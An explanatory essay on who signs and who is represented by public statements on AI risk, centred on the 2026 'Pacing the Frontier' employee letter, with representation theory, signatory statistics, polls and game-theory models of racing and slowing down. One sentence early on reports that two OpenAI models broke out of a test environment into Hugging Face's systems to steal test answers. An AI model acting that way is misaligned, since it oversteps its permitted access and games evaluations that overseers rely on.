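# Who should take part in public statements and governance of AI risk

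## Public statements on AI risk and the ways of taking part

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a public statement on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies ask the US government for help. A public statement is a text, such as an open letter, petition or declaration, that people or organisations publish under their names to influence others. Many have appeared on the dangers of AI since 2023, and they differ widely in who can sign them. Some are open only to employees of AI companies, some to selected experts, and others to anyone.

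The July statement's signatories start from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do much of the work of designing and training their successors. The signatories cannot predict how much this would speed up progress, but they see a real risk that AI will grow more capable faster than people learn to understand or control it. Industry, government and society might then need to gain time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has built the tools for slowing the whole field together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build these technical and governance tools, so that the world can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

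The signatories want the means of slowing AI development to exist in case the world needs them. The text contains no demand for a slowdown, although Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the staff had urged Washington to slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they do not want a pause. They were still alarmed. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

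Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). After the statement was published, Anthropic declared its support outright. OpenAI's reply, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was slightly more cautious. The company believes that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it, and hopes to contribute to work that the government leads. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counts both replies as official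 endorsements, which seems fair. Meta declined to comment. Google offered only a general commitment to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

The statement is only for employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on launch day. It includes chief scientists as well as recruiters, an account executive and a content producer, so the signatories share a type of employer rather than a type of expertise. Almost a quarter of them are anonymous, and readers have to trust that somebody verified where those people work.

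The rule leaves out people who had something to contribute. Speaking as outsiders, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, explained to Nolan why self-improving AI worries him, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, praised the agreement among rival companies. The rule also leaves out nearly everyone the text is about. The signatories write about what "industry, government, and society at large" may need, but they all come from industry.

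A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a decision, whether they make the technology, regulate it, use it or bear its risks. Affected people are those who would be harmed or would benefit, whether or not they can influence the outcome. Civil society means organisations that are neither governments nor companies, such as unions, churches, charities and campaign groups. Should some of these people have been able to sign? And if governments build the tools that the signatories asked for, who should have a say in how they work?

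### The two statements of 2023

The best-known earlier statements were less exclusive. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a letter asking for a six-month moratorium on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Anyone could sign it, and Elon Musk was among the most famous of those who did. The developers did not take up the suggestion and research went on, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

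Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects society, thought the letter missed the main concerns. She pointed to Google and Microsoft's hold on the market, creative workers who might lose their jobs, and companies that overhyped their products. She argued that talk of hypothetical long-term risks drew attention away from the regulation and enforcement that people needed immediately. Because she objected to the letter's content, an invitation to sign it would not have resolved her objection.

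The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. It states in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center, also a nonprofit, described the signatories as AI experts and public figures, and its staff verified them by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of three leading developers: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

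The organisers kept the statement to one sentence to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. An opinion is common knowledge when the people who hold it know that the others hold it too, and know that the others know this. Leaving out any remedy helped, because people who disagreed about what to do could still sign.

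The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war has a real basis because AI, like microbiology and nuclear physics, is a dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and harmful, often military, purposes. For example, an AI agent that finds security holes in software can help the owner fix them or help an attacker exploit them.

The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A blunter objection is that three of the signatories ran the companies in question and could have slowed the work themselves if they feared it might end in extinction. The complaint came up again in 2026, when Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web).

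The signatories of 2026 answered this in their text, and Axios describes their answer as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all of them race. But a developer that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so each has a reason to carry on whatever the others do. This convincingly explains why no company can hold back the whole field, but it does not excuse a chief executive from taking smaller steps. By Altman's own account, OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for its rivals. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

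### Who may sign

An eligibility rule is the condition a person must meet to sign a statement. The rules for statements on AI fall into roughly five kinds.

- Some statements are for insiders only, that is, for people who work for, or recently left, the organisation whose technology the statement is about. *Pacing the Frontier* is an example. In an earlier one, from 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked the companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism. With no effective government oversight, they argued in a passage that The Hill quotes, they were "among the few people who can hold them accountable".
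- Invited experts signed the extinction-risk statement of 2023, along with some public figures.
- A broad coalition draws its weight from people who would not normally appear together. The Future of Life Institute's later call for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, is of this kind; the Center for AI Safety, in its newsletter, described the backers as bipartisan.
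- An open petition takes anyone, as the pause letter of 2023 did.
- Companies or governments can sign as bodies. Microsoft organised a letter of 24 July 2026 in defence of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies under it.

The kinds overlap in practice. The superintelligence statement gathered over 50,000 names, which makes it a petition as much as a coalition.

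It also matters whether a company signs or its staff do. Meta was among the firms that backed the open-weights letter. Four days after that letter's date, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that talk from rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported. The two letters don't strictly contradict each other, since the open-weights letter is about who may have the models and *Pacing the Frontier* is about how fast they improve. Still, nobody could have inferred the opinion of Meta's scientists from the firm's signature, or the firm's position from its scientists' opinion.

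### Drafting, signing, advising, deciding and checking

Signing a public statement is one way of taking part in a decision about a technology, and probably the weakest. People can also draft texts, give advice when consulted, make the decision, or check that everyone complies.

The people who draft a statement decide what everyone else can agree to. Mowshowitz thinks some people signed only because the text said "pace" where earlier texts had said "pause" or "slowdown", and because it left out the full scale of the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was too soft. He would have written that the world may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz prefers that version on the merits but believes that "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. If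 he is right, the drafters had already settled among themselves an argument that outsiders might have expected to have in public.

Outsiders can help to organise a statement that they are not eligible to sign. Guidelight and Encode, which are not frontier developers, helped to organise one that was open only to those developers' employees. Similarly, in February 2026, workers at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against certain military uses of AI. Its organisers said that they had no affiliation with any AI company, as Axios reported in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

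Signing a public statement commits a person to fairly little. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed *Pacing the Frontier* but said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but The Decoder reports that he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic.

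In a consultation, someone else asks for views and then decides. Altman has already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, so he hardly needs a petition to be consulted. A shared decision gives participants a vote or a veto over the outcome, which is much more to ask for. *Pacing the Frontier* contains no proposal about who should hold such a vote. One of its signatories, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, believes that decisions about the pace of progress belong to democratic processes and not to individual labs. He adds that the public and policymakers cannot make those decisions without information that the labs now keep to themselves, so he would begin with more transparency about training and about how the companies use their models internally.

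Someone also has to verify any agreement to slow down, because a developer that agrees will want to know that its rivals have slowed down too. Outside experts told Nolan that the labs are looking for a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can do this. Amodei has suggested an agency modeled on the US aviation regulator, with the power to test frontier models and halt a dangerous release.

A good claim to one of these roles is not automatically a claim to another. An engineer who trains frontier models knows things that the drafters of a technical rule need. That is a reason to consult her, but not to give her a veto over a rule that restrains her employer or to let the employer certify its own compliance. A translator who may lose her living to AI has a case for some say in the decision, but her situation does not qualify her to inspect a data centre. When people object that a process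 left them out, it helps to ask which part they mean.

The stakes of being left out also depend on the kind of text. A law binds even people who had no part in drafting it. A letter binds nobody, however many people sign it, and someone who cannot sign *Pacing the Frontier* can publish a rival letter. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Their laws impose legal duties on developers, but the letter imposes none. The accord they want among the companies would bind only those that joined, and only if it included some means of enforcement.

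## What it means for a statement to be representative

Roughly one in twenty-five employees at the three companies with the most signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had signed it by the evening of its launch. Whether they can represent their colleagues depends on what "represent" means, and political theorists use the word in several ways.

### Pitkin's four senses

In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* still treats her account as the usual starting point. A group authorises its formal representatives, for example by electing them, and can hold them to account, for example by voting them out. Descriptive representatives resemble the group's members in appearance, interests or experience. Symbolic representatives stand for the group much as an emblem does, and are judged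 by whether the group accepts them. Substantive representatives are judged by whether the policies they promote are in the group's interest, though scholars disagree about whether that means giving people what they say they want.

A statement formally represents the people who signed it, because each of them agreed to the text. But signing gives them little authority to represent their colleagues, who did not elect them and cannot recall them if they dislike the text. A union leader who signs after a vote of the members has a stronger claim to represent them. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability can also mean simply explaining what one did and why, which signatories can do. On launch day, 70 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had left a public comment.

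The organisers seem to have given some thought to symbols. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints, an OpenAI employee says he signed with his real name, but the organisers decided it was cooler to list him as Roon, his pseudonym. Journalists and officials may see a well-known name as standing for a whole profession. In Pitkin's scheme, however, the people represented have to accept the symbol, and a list of signatories can't show what those who didn't sign think of it.

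Signatories can also act in the interest of people who have never heard of them. Whether they succeed depends on whether the US government builds tools for pacing AI and whether those tools help. The list of names isn't evidence about either, because a group that mirrored the population perfectly could still back a bad idea.

Pitkin thought that people could settle some disputes about representatives by making clear which sense they had in mind. That would help when a critic objects that AI engineers are nothing like the general public and a signatory replies that she is trying to protect everyone. The critic is talking about resemblance and the signatory about interests, so both may be right. It is a separate question whether people who bear the risk are owed representation in any of these senses.

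The encyclopedia also mentions Andrew Rehfeld's more permissive theory, under which someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. By that standard, the signatories represent AI workers as soon as the White House accepts that they do. This describes quite well how open letters gain influence, but it gives no reason to think the audience is right.

### Who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

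Resemblance is the easiest of the four senses to check with numbers. The launch-day copy of the list gives each signatory's employer. Later that day Andrew Trask, a machine-learning researcher, posted estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed. Mowshowitz also reprints that post. The table combines the list with Trask's estimates.

| Employer | Signatures at launch | Share of the list | Trask's count that evening | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
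|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47.0% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29.1% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google (staff: DeepMind) | 191 | 16.8% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5.5% | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 1.6% | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

The signatories do not resemble the workforce of the companies on the list. Anthropic has about 21% of the staff at Trask's three companies but supplied half of the signatures from them. Google DeepMind has 39% of the staff, and Google supplied 18% of the signatures. Senior people are also over-represented. Trask puts the overall share of staff who signed at 4%, but Mowshowitz notes that the share was much higher among the biggest names, apparently because the organisers concentrated on them. He also notes that xAI is missing from the list. Outsiders cannot compare the 267 anonymous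 signatories with their colleagues by role or seniority.

Trask's percentages are rough. A LinkedIn headcount misses staff without a profile and includes former staff who haven't updated theirs. He counted signatures by searching the statement's website for each company's name, which finds the name wherever it appears. A simple search would count at least two signatories twice because they give their affiliation as "Google DeepMind, Google".

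The Google figure has a bigger problem, because Trask divided signatories from all of Google by what appears to be the staff of DeepMind alone. The list labels nearly all these signatories just "Google", but at least one works in Google's cloud business. If a fifth of them work outside DeepMind, the share of DeepMind's staff who signed falls from 1.9% to about 1.6%. Dividing by Google's whole workforce would give a far smaller number, but most of those people have nothing to do with frontier models.

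None of this is likely to change the order of the companies, because LinkedIn's figures would have to be off by a factor of about three for OpenAI's rate to match Anthropic's.

### Signatures only bound support

People decided for themselves whether to sign, which statisticians call self-selection, so these percentages don't measure levels of support. Although 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, the other 90.2% did not necessarily disagree with the statement. Someone who did not sign may have opposed the text, feared for their job, disliked a phrase or never seen the link.

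Suppose that every signatory agrees with the text. Let *s* be the share of staff who signed and *q* the share of the others who also agree. Then

support = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

At Anthropic, *s* is 0.098, and the list contains no information about *q*. If no non-signers agree, support is 9.8%. If half of them do, it is about 55%, and if all of them do, it is 100%. At OpenAI, support could be anywhere from 3.3% to 100%. More signatures would narrow the range slowly, because each new one at Anthropic raises the lower limit by about 0.02 percentage points and leaves the upper limit at 100%.

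The figures do not show that the statement is more popular at Anthropic than at OpenAI. If only supporters sign, the signing rate is the share of staff who support the statement multiplied by the share of supporters who sign. Anthropic's 9.8% could mean that 90% of staff agreed and 11% of those signed, or that 20% agreed and 49% of those signed. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed, so employees who agreed with them had little to fear from signing and perhaps something to gain. OpenAI's chief executive did not sign, and that difference alone could explain a good part of the gap between the two companies' signing rates.

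A random sample would measure staff support much better, even with fewer people than the 546 Anthropic signatories whom Trask counted, solely because chance would decide whom to ask. Suppose somebody drew 400 Anthropic employees by lot and all of them answered. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error would be at most 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 4.9 percentage points. If 60% of the sample agreed with the statement, support among all staff would probably lie between 55% and 65%.

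How well a sample represents employees depends on how many of them answer. If 100 of 400 sampled employees refused to reply and 60% of the rest agreed, support in the sample could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, before any allowance for chance. Employees would also need to trust that their managers could not see their answers.

How much it matters whether the signatories are representative depends on what the signatures are supposed to prove. The list shows that senior scientists at rival companies are worried enough to say so publicly, which requires a minimum number of them rather than a proportion. Only claims about what AI workers in general think need a survey.

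### Why people signed the pause letter

Even the lower limit assumes that the signatories agree with what they signed. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec, looked into this after the 2023 pause letter in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories. People who had no time for an interview could fill in an online form.

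Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would lead to a six-month pause, and several did not think a pause was the right step. Most also did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

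Those who signed the letter wanted attention. Some hoped to reach regulators, and others a public they thought misunderstood AI. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, believed the letter gave companies cover to be cautious. The signatories' worries ranged from misinformation and lost jobs to the treatment of low-paid workers who label training data, but they all thought AI development was moving too fast.

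This paper was written for a university course and was not peer reviewed, and it acknowledges that its sample is tiny and biased. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied. The Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of experts before publication, and such early signatories may have little in common with the more than 50,000 people who had signed within two months. Still, even a few cases show that a signature need not mean agreement with the text. The interviews suggest that signatures on the pause letter were better evidence of unease about speed than of support for a moratorium. Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also had doubts about the remedy, as Sawyer's comment shows.

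### Surveys of experts

In a survey, the researchers choose whom to ask and put the same questions to everyone. Grace and colleagues (2024) probably ran the largest recent survey of AI experts, with 2,778 researchers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), a majority were optimistic, but between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. This suggests that the worry behind the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 is common among researchers, although giving an outcome a 10% chance is not the same as predicting it. The same paper mentions a poll in which 46% of readers of *Live Science*, a popular science site, wanted AI development halted. Readers who answer a website's poll select themselves, as people who sign petitions do, so the poll is more like a petition than a survey.

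People can believe a technology is dangerous without supporting a ban. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 250 AI researchers rated proposals about AI that would have experiences, such as pleasure or pain. On a scale where zero is neutral and negative numbers mean disagreement, a government ban scored −0.91 on average, immediate regulation scored −0.09, and the idea that developers should already be putting safeguards in place scored +0.79. The researchers might well answer differently about superintelligence, which is not the same thing as a machine with experiences. But these results are a reason to hesitate before inferring that people who fear extinction from AI support prohibition.

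Both surveys also covered AI researchers in general, not the staff of frontier developers, so neither provides the missing *q* for Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Polls of the public

The public is easier to sample. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll on the speed of AI development in the United States. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, drawn from a panel that NORC recruits by random selection. The margin of error was 2.9 points. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% answered too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered too fast.

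People can think something is going too fast without wanting the government to slow it down. A poll published in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) comes closer to measuring support for policy. YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Americans wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it. But most also thought that the country must develop AI faster than China. These wishes are hard to satisfy together unless China slows down too, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes much the same predicament.

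The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll about superintelligence, which neither of the earlier polls covered, and released it alongside its statement calling for a prohibition. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. A further 34% would allow it only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Together these groups make up 64%, which happens to match the earlier figure but measures something else.

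Respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI. They read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that many researchers thought these could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that proponents expected "enormous benefits" while critics warned of "extreme risks". The description is fairly balanced, but it is a lot to take in just before giving an opinion, and some respondents may not have had one until then. The stated margin of 2.2 points is exactly what the textbook formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it does not include the extra uncertainty from weighting. NORC's margin is wider even though its sample is larger.

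The sponsor then claimed more than its own data support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who support unregulated development as opposed, including the undecided. Yet Bryson Gillette classes 16% of adults as content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% as ambiguous. The 64% figure is much safer to quote.

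In the poll, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, a higher share than in any other group that Bryson Gillette lists. But the approach these workers supported most was heavily regulated development, so at least a few of them must have supported both. Because the two approaches are incompatible, it is hard to tell which one they would choose.

Wording and sponsorship were already a concern in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research, partly to replicate a YouGov poll. It found slightly less support than YouGov had, and thought its more neutral wording might be the reason. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023) reports that a new advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, launched a few months later with a YouGov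 poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down. Advocates have every reason to publish their most favourable results, but the news organisations' polls of 2026 point in the same direction, so the evidence that the public wants slower AI does not depend on the advocates' figures.

The people who signed the superintelligence statement include Nobel laureates, a duke and duchess, and Steve Bannon, and as a group they don't resemble the American population. But their request is close to what a majority of Americans told Bryson Gillette they wanted. In Pitkin's terms, they fail as descriptive representatives but do reasonably well as substantive ones, if serving people's interests means giving them what they say they want. These polls covered only US adults, so this holds only for Americans. The statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban, and a good poll is far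 better evidence of buy-in than any number of signatures.

People who agree on slowing down AI can also have different reasons for wanting it. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, a third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. The tools that AI employees have requested to pace automated AI research could work as intended without addressing that worry.

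## Statements signed only by insiders

People who sign a statement as insiders need not resemble anyone to be worth hearing, because they can offer testimony. A court does not ask whether the witness to a car crash is typical of the town, only what she could see and whether she has a reason to lie. The case for letting only employees sign a statement about their own technology rests on four claims:

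- Insiders know things that other people do not.
- They speak against their own interest, so they probably mean it.
- Rival companies whose employees sign together learn that each would accept restraint.
- Critics cannot dismiss the signatories as uninformed.

How well these claims hold up varies a lot from one letter to the next.

### What insiders know

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, made the claim to special knowledge most explicitly. It said that AI companies had a lot of non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how likely various harms were, but only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

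Even a company's own board may not get this information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, quote her as saying this made it "basically just impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked.

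*Pacing the Frontier* contains no such secrets. Its main factual claim is that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and Anthropic had published research on that subject a month earlier. Tim Fist, who works on technology policy, pointed out that the text lacks the conclusive evidence about risks and speed that might convince lawmakers. Mowshowitz, who relays Fist's point, thinks trying to include such evidence would have been a serious mistake.

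Readers therefore learn what the signatories have concluded, but have to trust that they had good grounds. The signatories' views are still somewhat informative. Matthew Rahtz of Google commented beside his signature that the recent pace of progress had been a shock even after three years of evaluating what AI can do. When progress surprises someone whose job is to measure it, outsiders have a reason to doubt their own forecasts too.

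But insiders' special knowledge covers a fairly narrow subject. An engineer may know whether a model can do a researcher's job without knowing whether China would keep an agreement to slow down. According to The Next Web, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. A diplomat or an expert on Chinese industry could say more about that than most of the 1,134 people on the list.

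### What it costs to sign

Courts give extra weight to a statement against the speaker's interest, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they are true. The 2024 signatories had a good claim to that extra weight. Saunders, one of them, writes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had threatened to cancel departing employees' vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Ordinary whistleblower protections were little help, since they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories therefore asked the companies for an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and for a promise not to punish people who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed.

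Five of the thirteen signatories were current employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name, and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously. Anonymity is a rough measure of how risky signing feels, since people may also want privacy for other reasons. By that measure, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Nanda also signed, felt much safer, since less than a quarter of its signatories withheld their names.

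One would expect this when employers approve of a text. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed *Pacing the Frontier*. Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that "we agree on a lot of the principles of that", according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. He also said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios does not specify which words, so the company's part may have been small. Still, an OpenAI employee who signed was hardly defying her employer, since it had helped write the text.

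A signature is good evidence of worry only if people who are not worried tend not to sign. Suppose that 30% of worried employees would sign a letter that is risky to sign, but only 3% of other employees would. If the two groups are the same size, a signature is ten times as likely to come from a worried employee as from an unworried one. If the chief executive then praises the letter and the rates rise to 40% and 20%, more people sign, but a signature is only twice as likely to come from a worried employee. These percentages are invented, but approval from leadership generally tends to add signatures while making each one weaker evidence of worry.

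Even with endorsement, signing could cost employees of AI companies money, because many own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. The sums may be large, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidential paperwork to go public, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). But the financial sacrifice is small, because one signature among more than a thousand hardly changes the chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown that protected a company's lead might even raise its value.

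Signing is also harder for employees of some companies than others. Meta did not back the letter, so a signature from a Meta employee is probably better evidence of conviction than one from an employee of Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed.

Giving up a job is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement. The launch-day list includes Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic. Six weeks later he quit and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence. His post attracted more than 150 million views. Coxon was clearly not following company policy, but resignations are not perfect evidence either, since people who leave may have other grievances and what they know soon goes out of date.

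### Why the companies don't just stop

Sinofsky wrote that the companies could just stop. The signatories answered that no company could accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone. A game with two companies, each of which either slows down or races, shows the extent to which that answer holds. The table gives Company A's payoff first and Company B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B slows | B races |
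|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to slow down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing, so it races again. B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. If A alone stops racing, B keeps racing, A's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and B's rises from 1 to 4.

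So far the game supports the signatories, but it fits poorly with the claim that rivals gain something by signing together. Schulman signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that the companies may need ways to coordinate. In this game, that knowledge changes nothing. A already knows that B would rather have 3 than 1, and A still does better by racing if B slows down.

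Common knowledge does help if racing alone is less tempting. Suppose a company that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, because its staff fear losing control of what they are building. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing down.

- If A slows down, it can expect 3*p*.
- If A races, it can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is *p* + 1.

Slowing down is better for A when 3*p* is greater than *p* + 1, which means when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company is willing to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will, and a joint letter could give them that confidence. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes the situation as a "deadly race", and someone who believes that should not be much tempted to keep racing if the other company slows down. But the players in this game are companies, and Gao cannot decide for OpenAI the way Amodei can for Anthropic.

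In the original game, companies have a reason to slow down only if somebody changes the payoffs. If a government fines a company *F* for racing, racing alone is worth 4 − *F* and racing against a racing rival is worth 1 − *F*. Once *F* is greater than 1, slowing down is better whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, the fine has to be greater than 2. This is a decent argument for what the signatories requested, because a government can fine a company for racing only if it can detect the racing. There is also a legal reason to involve the government. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, mentioned antitrust problems, since rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

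The objection still has some force, though, because the companies play repeatedly. Suppose each slows down as long as the other does, but races forever once the other has raced. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Slowing down forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Racing brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Slowing down is at least as good when δ is one third or more. Companies that care even moderately about the future could therefore hold back without a government forcing them to, as long as they can see what their rivals are doing and nobody can win permanently in a single round.

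The signatories fear that automated research might allow exactly that kind of win. But OpenAI's leaders seem to think some voluntary restraint is possible. The Business Times reports that in September 2026, Altman told his staff the company might pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, although some might refuse. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

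### Everyone outside the game

The table shows payoffs only for the two companies, and an outcome that is good for both of them may be bad for everyone else. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, two suspects would both do well if they kept silent, but most other people would prefer them to confess.

Suppose the public loses 10 whenever at least one company races. The companies ignore this loss when they compare 4 with 3. If racing became so profitable that both got 5 from it, they would have no dilemma and no reason to publish a letter. The public would still lose 10, so the companies' silence would not be a sign of safety.

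Outsiders can also lose when both companies slow down. Customers may pay more if two rivals agree to compete less, and patients may wait longer for a treatment that AI would have helped find. The amount of restraint that is best for the companies may not be best for any of these people.

Some signatories see this gap. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that companies and countries have an interest in developing AI as fast as possible, even if humanity would be better off if the future did "not arrive all at once". He is trying to speak for the people who are left out, but an insider's special knowledge does not include what those people would choose.

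### Doubts about motives

Critics question the signers' motives rather than their expertise, since it is hard to call the chief scientist of OpenAI uninformed about AI. Many suspect that incumbents want safety rules that newcomers cannot afford. The Next Web fairly describes this as "a charge, not a proven motive".

*Pacing the Frontier* leaves the design of the tools open, so its text does not settle whether they would favour the leading companies. A limit on the most capable models would bind the leaders first and let their rivals catch up, while a licence that costs millions to obtain would hold the rivals back. Anthropic's critics can point out that it did not sign the July letter in defence of open-weight models and that three days later it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, as Willison reports. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, and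 Anthropic would benefit commercially if fewer people could do that with its models. Anthropic also said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A measure can serve a company's interest and still be a good idea, but the company's employees are not the best people to vouch for it. Other industries have helped write their own safety rules, with mixed results.

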